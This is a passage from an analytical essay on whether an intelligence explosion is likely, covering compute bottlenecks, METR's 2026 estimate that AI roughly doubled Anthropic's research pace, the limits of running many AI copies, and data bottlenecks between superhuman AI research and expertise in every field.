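In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tested both assumptions on data from AI companies. In their baseline model, labour was a good substitute for computing power, so an explosion looked possible. When they allowed for the growing size of experiments, they found almost no substitution, so extra researchers would achieve little without extra chips. Their data on computing power and wages were limited. Both later worked on Cunningham's paper, which describes these findings as inconclusive.

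Eth and Davidson suggest several ways around the problem. AI researchers could choose experiments more carefully, fix mistakes before running them, and stop them as soon as the answer is clear. They could work more on methods that need little computing power, such as better tools and instructions for existing models. They could also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. However, OpenAI was predicting how a known method would behave at a larger size. It is harder to find out at small scale whether a new method will work at all, and AI agents have so far been poor at choosing which experiments to pursue.

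Training runs cause a related delay, since the largest can take three months or more. If each generation of AI has to wait for one, the time between generations cannot keep shrinking. Eth and Davidson answer that companies could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten the runs. If training became 30 times as efficient, a company could cut a run to a third of its length and still train a model with ten times as much effective compute. Progress could then accelerate, but more slowly than if all the gains went into better models.

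### Gains that appear only at larger scale

Even if experiments needed no computing power, a fixed number of chips could reduce r in another way. Some of the best software ideas help only in large training runs. Chan and colleagues give the example of the Transformer, which improves performance greatly with a lot of computing power but relatively little with a small amount. Eth and Davidson add that each increase in scale may have given researchers a new set of easy discoveries, because nobody had designed algorithms for that scale before. If the number of chips were fixed, researchers would stop getting new discoveries this way.

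Davidson suggests in the Forethought essay that software progress might be half as fast if the computing power for training stayed constant. He says this would halve r and could very plausibly prevent a software intelligence explosion, though he otherwise expects one to be possible. Halving the central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 gives 0.6 to 0.95, all below 1. Eth and Davidson's lower range of 0.5 to 2 already allows for this effect, so halving that range would count it twice.

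The evidence for an effect of this size is limited. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that better pretraining algorithms increased efficiency 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Measured in doublings, progress at small scale was a little less than half as fast. This fits Davidson's guess, but a company with fixed chips would be working at today's largest scale or beyond, where many more discoveries may be left than for small models.

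Companies will probably also keep buying chips after AI reaches human level. New chips would allow more experiments and larger training runs, so progress could stay fast even if software improvements alone would not sustain it. The pace would depend partly on how quickly companies could build data centres and find the power to run them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, but warn that shortages of power and capital may slow that growth.

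## How much AI was speeding up AI research in 2026

The historical estimates of r come from years when people did almost all AI research. By late 2026, AI agents were doing part of it at the leading companies, so researchers could start to measure the effect on the speed of research. Anthropic let an outside group study its internal records, and OpenAI published its own measurements.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

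The most detailed study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training, staffing and the use of AI. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), although Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

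METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most, but not all, of the team held this view. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, is the part of the evidence that outsiders can see. It relies mostly on Anthropic's private benchmarks. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd could not get a clear account of how the two indices differ. His best guess is that Anthropic's contains more coding and agent tasks, while Epoch's depends more on mathematics at the upper end.

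In METR's main analysis, AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions, for example about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

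METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the change. It thinks causes other than AI probably mattered a lot in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace doubled, an 80% share would mean AI alone had raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate.

METR also found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be its most important finding for the length of the gap, but as Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic redacted the analysis, so readers cannot check it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration are also missing. METR was able to say where a redaction mattered, but it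 admits that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

METR's access was also limited. It worked from records and interviews, did not ask for or receive the unreleased models to test, and could not insist when Anthropic declined a request. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

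In a public report in August, Anthropic estimated that AI had less than doubled the pace of its research. Anthropic was less sure in the private version, and from its figures METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 on one of the company's leading indicators. METR seems to have hoped for a different result, and Mowshowitz reports that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

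### Other explanations for the faster pace

A late improvement in training methods could produce the same curve. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration, of about 90%, to April 2024, roughly when developers began using reinforcement learning to train models that reason at length. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that this acceleration happened at OpenAI, whose models then raised the overall record. Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024, but they show one of about the same size in late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, by a factor of about two. Nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's acceleration, because agents were not yet good enough. Anthropic may have benefited from reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

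This fits several of METR's observations, including the lower figure for all developers and the large role of other causes in late 2025. The scores of newer, unreleased models made METR more confident that the change was lasting and not a single jump, but a late start on reasoning training could also have lasting effects. Anthropic removed the evidence on causes, which would distinguish the two explanations.

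Some of the rise may also come from a one-time jump. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that the data also fit a sudden gain when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger kind of model than its Opus line. In that version, growth after the jump was 1.63 times the earlier rate, which is still an acceleration but a smaller one.

### A faster researcher and faster progress

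In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees voting with emoji said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work in October. That can be true even if the company's models improve only twice as fast.

Suppose AI makes every researcher nine times as fast. They still have to test their ideas on the same number of chips. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, researchers find better algorithms √9 = 3 times as fast. Larger training runs, the other source of progress, grow no faster than before. If each source used to supply half of all progress, the overall rate doubles, because half of 3 plus half of 1 is 2.

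Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons in the other direction, from faster progress to faster researchers. She estimates that algorithms would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. She widens this range to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain, then squares it to get a researcher speed-up of 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so each further improvement takes more work after some months at the higher pace. She therefore raises her estimate to about 10 times.

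Cotra means that researchers think, read and type ten times as fast, as if they lived through ten days for each day that passes outside. Forecasters call this measure serial labour acceleration. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, because they would have to coordinate and would duplicate one another's work.

Cotra notes that her estimate of 10 closely matches the 12 from the polls. The match is weak support for either number, because her inputs are round figures and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

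People also tend to report how much faster they work, rather than how much more valuable their work becomes. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. Presumably many of the extra experiments would not have been worth a day or two of work.

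We also can't tell how much AI was speeding up research from the amount of code written. Anthropic's researchers were producing about eight times as much code, but METR (2026) showed in July that this could have happened in two ways. AI could have made coding at least 23 times as fast, with the extra code worth little because researchers were held up by their other work. Or AI could have sped up coding much less, with each extra piece of code being very useful.

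A randomised trial would be better evidence, but trials have become hard to run. METR found in early 2025 that AI tools made experienced open-source programmers about 20% slower. It began a new trial that August with later tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that the results are unreliable, mainly because many programmers chose not to take part to avoid working without AI. These are probably the programmers AI helps most, so the trial would understate AI's effect.

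### What researchers would give up to keep their AI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) describes how coding agents are speeding up the company's research and where they still perform unevenly. It covers how much staff use the agents, what that costs compared with human labour, how much code the company produces, and how many experiments it runs.

OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep using its best models instead of GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff, according to *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026). Unlike an emoji vote, this question makes people weigh AI against something else they need.

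Tadepalli uses these answers to estimate the speed-up. He had at first largely endorsed METR's findings. Using a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, he had calculated that AI would raise the overall pace of research about 1.6-fold if it made researchers work seven times as fast. That sevenfold figure would mean that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, than give up its best AI. He suspects Anthropic's researchers would disagree with both comparisons.

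His figures fit a simple rule. The number of researchers counts only as its square root, because people working side by side get in each other's way, so a staff of one forty-ninth the size is offset by a factor of seven in speed. Applied to the OpenAI survey, the rule gives the following:

speed-up = (1 / 0.6)^0.5 ≈ 1.29

since a team that gives up 40% of its staff keeps 60%. For computing power, the exponent that reproduces his 91% is about 0.8:

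speed-up = (1 / 0.7)^0.8 ≈ 1.33

Both answers come to about 1.3, far below 7 or 12. In Greenblatt's model, a speed-up of that size makes overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be larger, but not much larger.

The survey is a useful check on the polls, but 1.3 is probably too low to compare with METR's result, because the researchers were comparing the newest models with GPT-5.2, which was already helping them. If GPT-5.2 had made them twice as fast as they were without AI, the total speedup would be about 2.6. METR's baseline period ended two months before GPT-5.2 came out, so some of the gain METR measured could come from models of that generation. The survey also covers a different company. The trade that Tadepalli finds absurd is hard to interpret, since a rule that works for losing 40% of a team may fail for losing 98%, when hardly anyone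 would be left to direct the AI.

His other objection is that METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but not for experiments. If Anthropic had increased its computing power for experiments at twice the usual rate, Greenblatt's model would predict progress 1.24 times as fast, with no extra help from AI. Tadepalli thinks something like this is very likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. He expects computing power for experiments to explain about as much of the acceleration as AI does.

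That seems a serious gap in the public version of METR's case. Still, 1.24 times 1.12 is only about 1.4, which matches METR's estimate for all developers but is much too small to explain a doubling. If Anthropic did double its pace, then either AI was helping more than the OpenAI survey implies or something else, such as late reasoning training, contributed.

Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind, which had fallen behind OpenAI and Anthropic but released highly competitive models in late 2026. Its published results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's description of Anthropic. If leadership in the field depended on having the best internal AI, a company with weaker AI should have found it hard to catch up. He admits that DeepMind may still be behind in models it has not released.

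### Whether automation is already offsetting a slowdown

None of these figures shows a catch-up slowdown. On the well-specified tasks that AECI measures, Anthropic's progress sped up or at worst stayed about the same, even though AI had already passed human experts at some tasks of this kind. A shortage of better human examples may have held progress back while automated research more than made up for it. But the published evidence can be explained without such a hidden loss, and there is less reason to expect one where a program can check the answers.

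The slowdown had probably not begun in AI research itself. AI had not yet matched experts in tests of open-ended research, and at Anthropic it was mainly helping people do research, with only early signs of more independent work. People still chose most of the directions and could still show AI how to do better. We therefore cannot tell from METR's result whether automation would overcome a slowdown that starts at expert level. The result also covers only AI research, as Tadepalli stresses, although the AI Futures Project used it in revising its dates for AI that beats experts in every field.

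The figures give some idea of how much AI could offset a slowdown. Suppose the loss of human examples halved the pace of progress, which is about the most that Davidson expects. If AI's contribution stayed at the 1.8-fold gain implied by METR's estimates, progress would continue at 90% of its old rate, a slowdown hardly anyone would notice. With the 1.12-fold gain that Tadepalli derives from the OpenAI survey, the rate would fall to 56%.

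Even the larger gain would not last by itself. Cotra argues that because discoveries get harder, AI has to speed researchers up more and more just to keep overall progress at twice its old rate. If AI's research skill stopped improving once researchers were ten times as fast as before, progress would gradually slow towards its original rate. A catch-up slowdown in research skill would therefore weaken the AI-driven speedup that is supposed to offset it. A repeat of METR's study in a year or two could test for this by checking whether progress is still speeding up once AI chooses the experiments as well as running them. The study would be far more informative if Anthropic also let METR publish how much computing power those experiments used.

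## Whether many copies of a human-level AI are enough

A catch-up slowdown would matter less if companies could make up for it by running many copies of an AI. Even if individual AIs stayed near the level of human experts for years, a company could run millions of copies, run each one faster than a person thinks, and have them all learn from what any one of them does. Together, the copies might outperform any human organisation, even though no single copy was a genius. On this view, companies could close the gap between AGI and superintelligence by adding enough chips.

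### What copying adds

It takes more than twenty years to raise and train a human researcher, but running another copy of a trained AI takes only more chips. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay about AI that is only modestly better than people, points out that human projects sometimes wait for the one person who understands some part of the work. A team of AIs could copy that member instead of waiting.

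Copies could also share what they learn more directly than people can. Genewein and colleagues note that AIs with the same internal numbers could pool the changes training makes to those numbers, so every copy would benefit from the experience of all. The copies would have to keep their numbers synchronized. A commenter on the forum post *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* doubts that anyone could train a million copies separately on a million tasks and then merge them into one model of the same size that does every task as well. Training on one task tends to make a model slightly worse at others.

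### Eighteen times as many researchers

Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, gives the argument some figures. Bloom and his co-authors estimated that keeping up the pace takes about 18 times as much research effort as it did in the early 1970s. Genewein and colleagues ask how long a workforce of AI researchers would take to grow by the same factor. If effective compute grows tenfold a year and the whole increase goes into running more copies, the answer is the t for which 10^t = 18:

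t = log₁₀ 18 ≈ 1.26 years

This is about 15 months for an increase that took people four decades. Genewein and colleagues add that a company could make the same increase within hours by reassigning chips from other work.

Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that part of the tenfold growth comes from spending more on chips, so the extra copies would not be free. They estimate that without the extra spending, the cost of running a given AI falls at least fourfold a year, which lengthens the 15 months to about 25. They also say the argument covers only the thinking part of research. Bloom and his co-authors measured effort by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so their 18-fold increase includes laboratories and equipment, which copies of an AI do not supply.

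If thinking were the only input, copies would far more than offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Research effort on chips grew 18-fold in about 43 years, or tenfold every 34 years. If copies increased that effort tenfold every year, they could sustain Moore's law at about 34 times its historical pace, and the number of transistors on a chip would double every three weeks, faster than any factory could manage. The growing difficulty of ideas is therefore a weak objection to the copies argument. The serious objections concern how much a large number of copies can do at once.

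### Being a superintelligence and building one

Some people conclude that a large enough collective of human-level AIs would already be a superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue otherwise if millions or billions of copies each run orders of magnitude faster than today's systems. This almost follows from their definition, which compares a superintelligence with tens of thousands of experts. The same number of copies of an expert-level AI would meet the definition if they ran at ten times human speed and coordinated as well as the experts.

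Genewein and colleagues define AGI as matching only the median person, and ten thousand median people are not equivalent to a research field. The AI Futures Project defines superintelligence by comparing an AI with the best individual human, so whether many copies qualify depends on whether a collective counts as one AI. Human organisations are also superintelligent in this sense, as Genewein and colleagues say, so we cannot tell from the label what a collective of AIs could do that a large company cannot.

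Others make the more substantial claim that the collective would soon build something smarter than any of its members. This could be false, because it requires the copies to do AI research well and their numbers to speed it up. A large workforce would start the feedback from better AI to faster research sooner if that feedback is strong, but would use up the easy discoveries sooner if it is weak.

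### Work that has to be done in order

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, apply a rule from computing called Amdahl's law. If N workers can divide a share p of a project among themselves, and the rest has to be done in sequence, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

Suppose a project would take one AI ten years, and a tenth of the work is sequential because each step depends on the result of the last. A thousand copies would do the nine years of divisible work in a little over three days, but the sequential work would still take a year, so they would finish 9.9 times as fast as one copy. A million copies would do the divisible work in about five minutes and finish 10 times as fast as one copy.

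Running each copy faster shortens the last year if that year is spent thinking. At ten times the speed, it takes about five weeks. If the year is spent waiting for training runs or for a factory to make a chip, neither more copies nor faster ones will help much.

The thousand copies could also work on a thousand projects at once, so total output could grow much more than the speed of any one project. But the length of the gap depends mainly on the longest chain of steps that depend on one another. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* makes the related point that forecasts, which usually estimate how fast the supply of research effort will grow, should also estimate how fast we will get better at using so much effort at once.

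Mieczkowski and colleagues tested the rule on teams of up to five copies of the same model, giving each team 20 small programming tasks. When the researchers assigned the tasks in advance, teams sped up most if the tasks were independent. If most of the tasks formed a chain, teams finished only 13% faster than a single agent and used nearly six times as many tokens. When the agents had to divide the work themselves, the median run was slower than a single agent. The agents edited the same files at the same time, overwrote one another's work, and began tasks before a teammate had written the parts they needed.

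The number of pairs of agents that might need to talk also grows faster than the team. Five agents form 10 pairs, and a thousand form 499,500. Having one of the thousand coordinate the rest reduces this to 999 links, but the coordinator may become a bottleneck.

### Larger teams in practice

Much larger teams can work well on suitable problems. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) presented the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which dozens of agents wrote in 11 days. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second attempt, in which one lead agent and 999 helpers produced a proof in 28.7 hours with a third as many output tokens.

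This was about nine times as fast, with at least ten times as many agents, but the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of team size because the second team ran a newer model and started with 47 proved lemmas from the first attempt and a list of 59 intermediate statements to aim for. Although Wiles's proof had existed since 1995 and a program could check each piece as soon as an agent finished it, early attempts at the September proof failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. A platform that recorded which pieces were ready to work on solved the problem.

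Results on other tasks vary widely. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports that teams did up to about 81% better than a single agent on some tasks, but 39% to 70% worse on planning problems in which each choice constrains the next. The total computing budget was fixed, so each agent in a team had only a share of it. In *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026), larger teams usually did better on a set of research tasks, but there were exceptions. With one model, teams of three beat teams of five, and with another, teams of five overtook teams of seven after about five tasks.

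The most encouraging results come from *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis et al., 2026), which tested copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 25 unfamiliar games without instructions and let some copies share their findings as they played. Three agents that communicated solved as many games as 13 that did not, and five solved as many as 33. In one game, no single agent succeeded in 64 attempts, while teams of five succeeded 65% of the time. Luck is unlikely to explain this difference, because even if a single agent's true chance of success was 4.6%, about the highest that fits 64 failures, five independent agents would have succeeded only about 21% of the time.

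Park and colleagues also found limits. With little computing power, independent agents did better, because communication used up effort before it produced any benefit. Communication also did not help on a set of computer tasks where agents could not reliably tell a better partial solution from a worse one. Most of the 25 games were too hard for every team. Park and colleagues mention that the newer model GPT-6 Astra now succeeds at these games easily, so on this test a better model achieved far more than five copies of an older one.

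These teams may be far from the best possible. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) notes that many team setups relied on elaborate prompts, and expects developers to start training agents to cooperate. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (2026) reports that the software company Cursor had swarms build a database program from scratch, and that better coordination gave similar quality at a fraction of the cost. But better coordination does not shorten a chain of steps in which each step depends on the one before.

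### Identical copies make the same mistakes

A thousand human experts have different teachers, experiences and prejudices. A thousand copies of one AI start with the same ones. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measure the loss with a formula from survey statistics:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between their answers. If the answers are independent, ρ is 0 and every agent counts fully. If ρ is 0.1, a thousand copies are equivalent to about 9.9 independent agents, and adding more copies can never raise that number above ten.

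In their experiments, ρ was usually much higher. On hard multiple-choice questions, 30 copies that debated their answers produced about as much variety as a single agent. On mathematics problems, 30 debating copies were equivalent to about 1.8 independent answers, compared with about 6 when each copy reconsidered only its own answer. Most of the models were small, and the agents answered short questions without any way to check their answers, so the figures may not apply to a large project with tests.

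Mixing models from different developers reduced the correlation. A company may want its copies to pool everything they learn, but pooling keeps them alike, which makes the correlation harder to reduce.

Shared errors matter when copies of an AI judge research. Claude Fable 5 was right 60% of the time when it compared pairs of AI safety proposals. If 101 judges were each that accurate and erred independently, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time. But 101 copies of Fable 5 would mostly share its bias towards proposals that answer the question closely, so voting would repeat the resulting mistakes and make them look more certain.

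### Chips for copies or chips for experiments

Copies run on the same chips that AI companies need for experiments. If labour counts for a third of the input to AI research, as Ho and Whitfill's figures suggest, 18 times as many researchers with the same experiments would produce only about 2.6 times as much research (18^(1/3)).

Even that is too generous if the stock of chips is fixed, because running more copies leaves fewer chips for experiments. On these assumptions, a company gets the most research done by using a third of its chips to run researchers and the rest for experiments. If it used 90% for researchers instead, it would have 2.7 times as many, but experiments would fall to 15% of their former level and research output would drop by about 60%.

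The futurist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, cites a figure from OpenAI that is consistent with this. Its researchers used 124 times as many tokens each as before but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. This may be because chips were scarce or because many of the extra tokens went to low-value work.

### Ideas that no member has

Naam argues that adding agents mostly increases speed and does very little to help them solve harder problems. His main evidence comes from experiments with modest numbers of agents, which he extrapolates to a billion, so his estimates for very large numbers are guesses. The introduction to his essay mentions a possible counterexample, the Navier–Stokes solution, which many people credit to a large swarm, reportedly of 10,000 agents. We cannot tell how much the swarm's size contributed without a smaller team's attempt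 at the same problem.

Many copies are plausibly enough when a problem splits into parts that are easy to check, as in formally proving known theorems, searching for security flaws or translating large programs. They can also be enough to find a new idea if each copy has a small chance of finding it and a test can confirm it. Park and colleagues' teams went further by combining their members' partial discoveries to win a game that no agent had won alone. A group may also reach an idea that no member had at the start if every step towards it brings a visible gain.

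Extra copies help least when the steps bring no such gain, or when all the copies dismiss the right approach for the same reason. Choosing a new direction for AI research is often like this, and a collective may need to do it to build a superintelligence. Second Thoughts gives the example of general relativity. The observations of the time did not require it, and without Einstein it might have come much later, even with many other physicists working. A million copies of one of those physicists might not have found it sooner. A million Einsteins would have done better, but according to the essay they would have spent much of their time on routine work or waiting for experiments.

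## From superhuman AI research to superhuman work in every field

A company that builds a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will no longer need human researchers, but it will not yet have a Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which must match the best people in almost every kind of cognitive work. Most of that work happens outside AI companies, and they have little data about it. Some forecasters expect the step from SAR to TED-AI to take months, while others think it could take five years, twenty years or longer.

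Mowshowitz argues that a TED-AI would soon follow a SAR, because a company can use the SAR to build better AIs. Tadepalli objects that the recent evidence does not address this step. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast is evidence about how soon AI will automate AI research. Many people who expect superintelligence to take a long time accept that this automation may happen soon. They doubt that superhuman work in other fields will quickly follow, because they think AI will lack data from those fields, and nothing in METR's report should change their minds. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but has not thought about it enough to take a side.

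He is right about METR's report, and the AI Futures Project's model, which is behind the best-known forecast, does not supply what the report lacks. The model calculates AI's general ability from its skill at AI research, using a conversion that the project calls "very rough". It also assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. If developers need longer to collect data on law or engineering than to improve their algorithms, the model will predict TED-AI too early even if it predicts the SAR correctly. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, lengthened his timeline partly for this reason.

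Superhuman AI research could come long before superhuman work in every field. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, predicts that models will be superhuman engineers of large computing clusters within a few years. He thinks this will make experiments much easier without making the models dramatically different in nature.

### Skills that nobody has written down

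Tom Reed argues that much of the data AI would need does not exist yet. Experts' knowledge is often tacit, meaning they can do something but have never put it into words. Transformer illustrates his argument with TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Suppose every employee wore a camera, narrated the job and answered the AI's questions. Reed suspects that the AI would need months of recordings to begin with, that the first attempt to learn from them would fail, and that developers would then have to work out how to use this kind of data. Such delays could add up to several years.

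In chip-making, even a clever learner might have to wait for results. An advanced chip spends roughly three months in the factory, so an engineer who changes an early step may not see the full effect for about that long. If an AI needs eight successive rounds of trial and error, it will take about two years, even if it thinks instantly. A better learner would need fewer rounds, but each would still take about three months.

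Dwarkesh Patel's version of the argument, which Transformer quoted in July 2026, was that models need "mind-stretching amounts of human expert trajectories in every single field and skill", meaning step-by-step records of experts doing tasks. He was describing data that AI companies already pay for by hiring specialists in Microsoft Word to convert old documents, lawyers to write realistic securities filings and consultants to produce sample market research. Hundreds of experts contribute to each skill, and the model tries each practice task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might do it once or twice.

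Patel also explains why this matters less for common jobs. A company pays for the training once and spreads the cost over billions of uses, so even very inefficient training in accounting can be worth buying. Equally inefficient training in a skill that only 200 people have would probably never pay for itself. AI could therefore take over a large share of office work while learning as inefficiently as it does now, and still fall well short of doing "virtually all" cognitive tasks.

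Patel has since become much less doubtful. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects automated AI research to produce AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

### What self-driving cars show

AlphaZero mastered chess in about four hours of training by playing against itself, where its mistakes couldn't hurt anyone. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for their scepticism about a sudden AI takeoff, contrast this with self-driving cars. According to Transformer, they argue that the cars also improved through experience but took decades, because safety and practical considerations limited how fast each version could learn. Developers need a car to be fairly safe before they can let it collect the experience that improves the next version.

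This example involves at least two delays. Self-driving cars were slow to develop partly because their software learns inefficiently. Patel notes that a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. He estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed a thousand to ten thousand times as much data as the teenager, even if we count the teenager's sixteen years of everyday experience as training. A more efficient learner would have removed much of this delay.

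Better learning would not have removed the time needed to prove that self-driving cars are safe, because a company would still have to drive them enough miles to measure how often they cause deaths. American roads have about one death for every 80 million miles of driving. Cars exactly that dangerous would still have a 5% chance of covering 240 million miles without a death, since e^−3 ≈ 0.05. However well its cars had learned to drive, a company would therefore need about 240 million miles with no deaths to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no worse than human drivers.

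The second delay slows the use of AI more than it slows gains in ability. A system may drive well for years before anyone can prove it, and TED-AI is defined by what a system can do. Mistakes also do less harm in most office work, where a lawyer can correct a bad draft before anyone signs it. The history of self-driving cars is a reasonable guide to how long AI will take to reach surgery or running a power grid, but I don't expect market research to take as long.

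### Inventing a better learner first

Forethought replies that nobody has to teach today's data-hungry models every job. In Davidson's scenario, AI first becomes superhuman at AI research inside a data centre. It then designs a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does, and only afterwards moves on to law, medicine and the rest of the economy.

Skeptics doubt that an algorithm developed on digital tasks would work on real-world ones, since trained models often do badly outside the fields they trained on. Davidson answers that this confuses a trained network with the algorithm that trained it. A network trained only on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm produced networks that mastered each game. Researchers designed the Transformer for text, and it also works for images, sound and controlling robots. Evolution shaped the human brain for life on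 the savanna, yet people use it to study string theory. AI companies can also deliberately look for algorithms that transfer to new fields, which evolution could not. They could develop a learner on coding and mathematics, test it on *World of Warcraft*, accounting software and awkward government computer systems, and keep only the changes that help everywhere.

The examples are good evidence that learning algorithms transfer between fields, but the reply depends on efficient learning transferring too, and AlphaZero and the Transformer do not show that. AlphaZero played tens of millions of games to master chess, and had to start again for Go with a perfect simulator of the new game. The Transformer has needed a great deal of data in each new field. Patel argues that robotics still lags because models learn so inefficiently that millions of hours of demonstrations are not enough, although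 a person can learn to operate a robot arm remotely within hours.

The brain is a better example, since it learns efficiently in many fields. But it evolved in a world of noise, delayed consequences and other people, and only later took on tidy problems like programs and proofs. An algorithm tuned on those tidy problems would have to transfer to messy ones, which may be harder.

Davidson himself is unsure that training from scratch will become as efficient as human learning, because it is unclear how much language models have improved at this. He has more hope for learning within the context window, where models can already learn from a few examples. He expects this to require a memory made of the model's internal representations instead of words. AI could also supplement a small amount of real data with artificial data generated from it. Skeptics object that a model must understand a messy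 workplace before it can simulate one, and that it needs the missing real data to gain that understanding. A small real sample might be enough to start with, but only if the model can learn a lot from it.

### Three hundred years of recorded work

Davidson estimates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore head cameras, AI would have 300 years' worth of experience within four months. The arithmetic is right, since 1,000 people working for four months accumulate 4,000 months, or 333 years, of ordinary employment, which is about eight 40-year careers.

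AI companies could easily afford the recordings. The US government's standard classification lists 867 occupations, and paying 1,000 people in each of them $20,000 for their recordings would cost about $17 billion. According to Transformer, AI companies spend tens of billions of dollars a year on computing power.

Whether 333 years is enough depends on the learner. The table covers a job that a person learns in three years, on the generous assumption that watching a recording is as useful as doing the work.

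| Experience the AI needs, compared with a person | Years of recordings | People recording for four months |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 3 | 9 |
| 100 times as much | 300 | 900 |
| 1,000 times as much | 3,000 | 9,000 |
| 10,000 times as much | 30,000 | 90,000 |

Davidson's plan therefore leaves a lot of room for error. Even if the AI needed about 110 times as much experience as a person, 1,000 volunteers would be enough. But at the ratios Patel gives for driving, 1,000 would be too few, and many specialised jobs do not have 90,000 people in them.

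The total also doesn't show the shortage of long examples that Kosoy expected. If people do projects of L months one after another, a four-month recording contains on average (4 − L)/L complete projects. A thousand recordings would include about 16,000 complete week-long projects, 3,000 month-long ones and 330 three-month ones, but no six-month ones. The AI could piece together longer projects from recordings of people at different stages, and an experienced manager's decisions already reflect the results of earlier projects. This might be enough for the AI to copy the manager, but to do better it would need to find out how the decisions turned out.

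Some knowledge is specific to one job, such as how a firm's old billing system really works. Davidson accepts that AI would learn this more slowly, by shadowing the person who does the job.

The AI Futures Project's working test for TED-AI allows some of this learning, because the AI gets three months to prepare and need not do all the jobs at once. An AI that knew almost nothing about most jobs could pass if it learned them in those three months. Recording 1,000 people for four months would take too long, but recording 2,000 people for two months would produce the same 333 years of recordings and leave a month for training.

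### Software support and drug trials

Software support suits Forethought's argument well. A customer reports a fault, the AI suggests a fix, and it is soon clear whether the fix worked. Suppose a company handles 10,000 such requests a day, and a new version of its AI solves 82% of them where the old one solved 80%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the company would need about 6,000 requests for each version, or little more than a day's worth in total. It could go through ten rounds of improvement in two weeks. The company also has years of old requests to learn from, and a mistake usually causes only some annoyance and another message.

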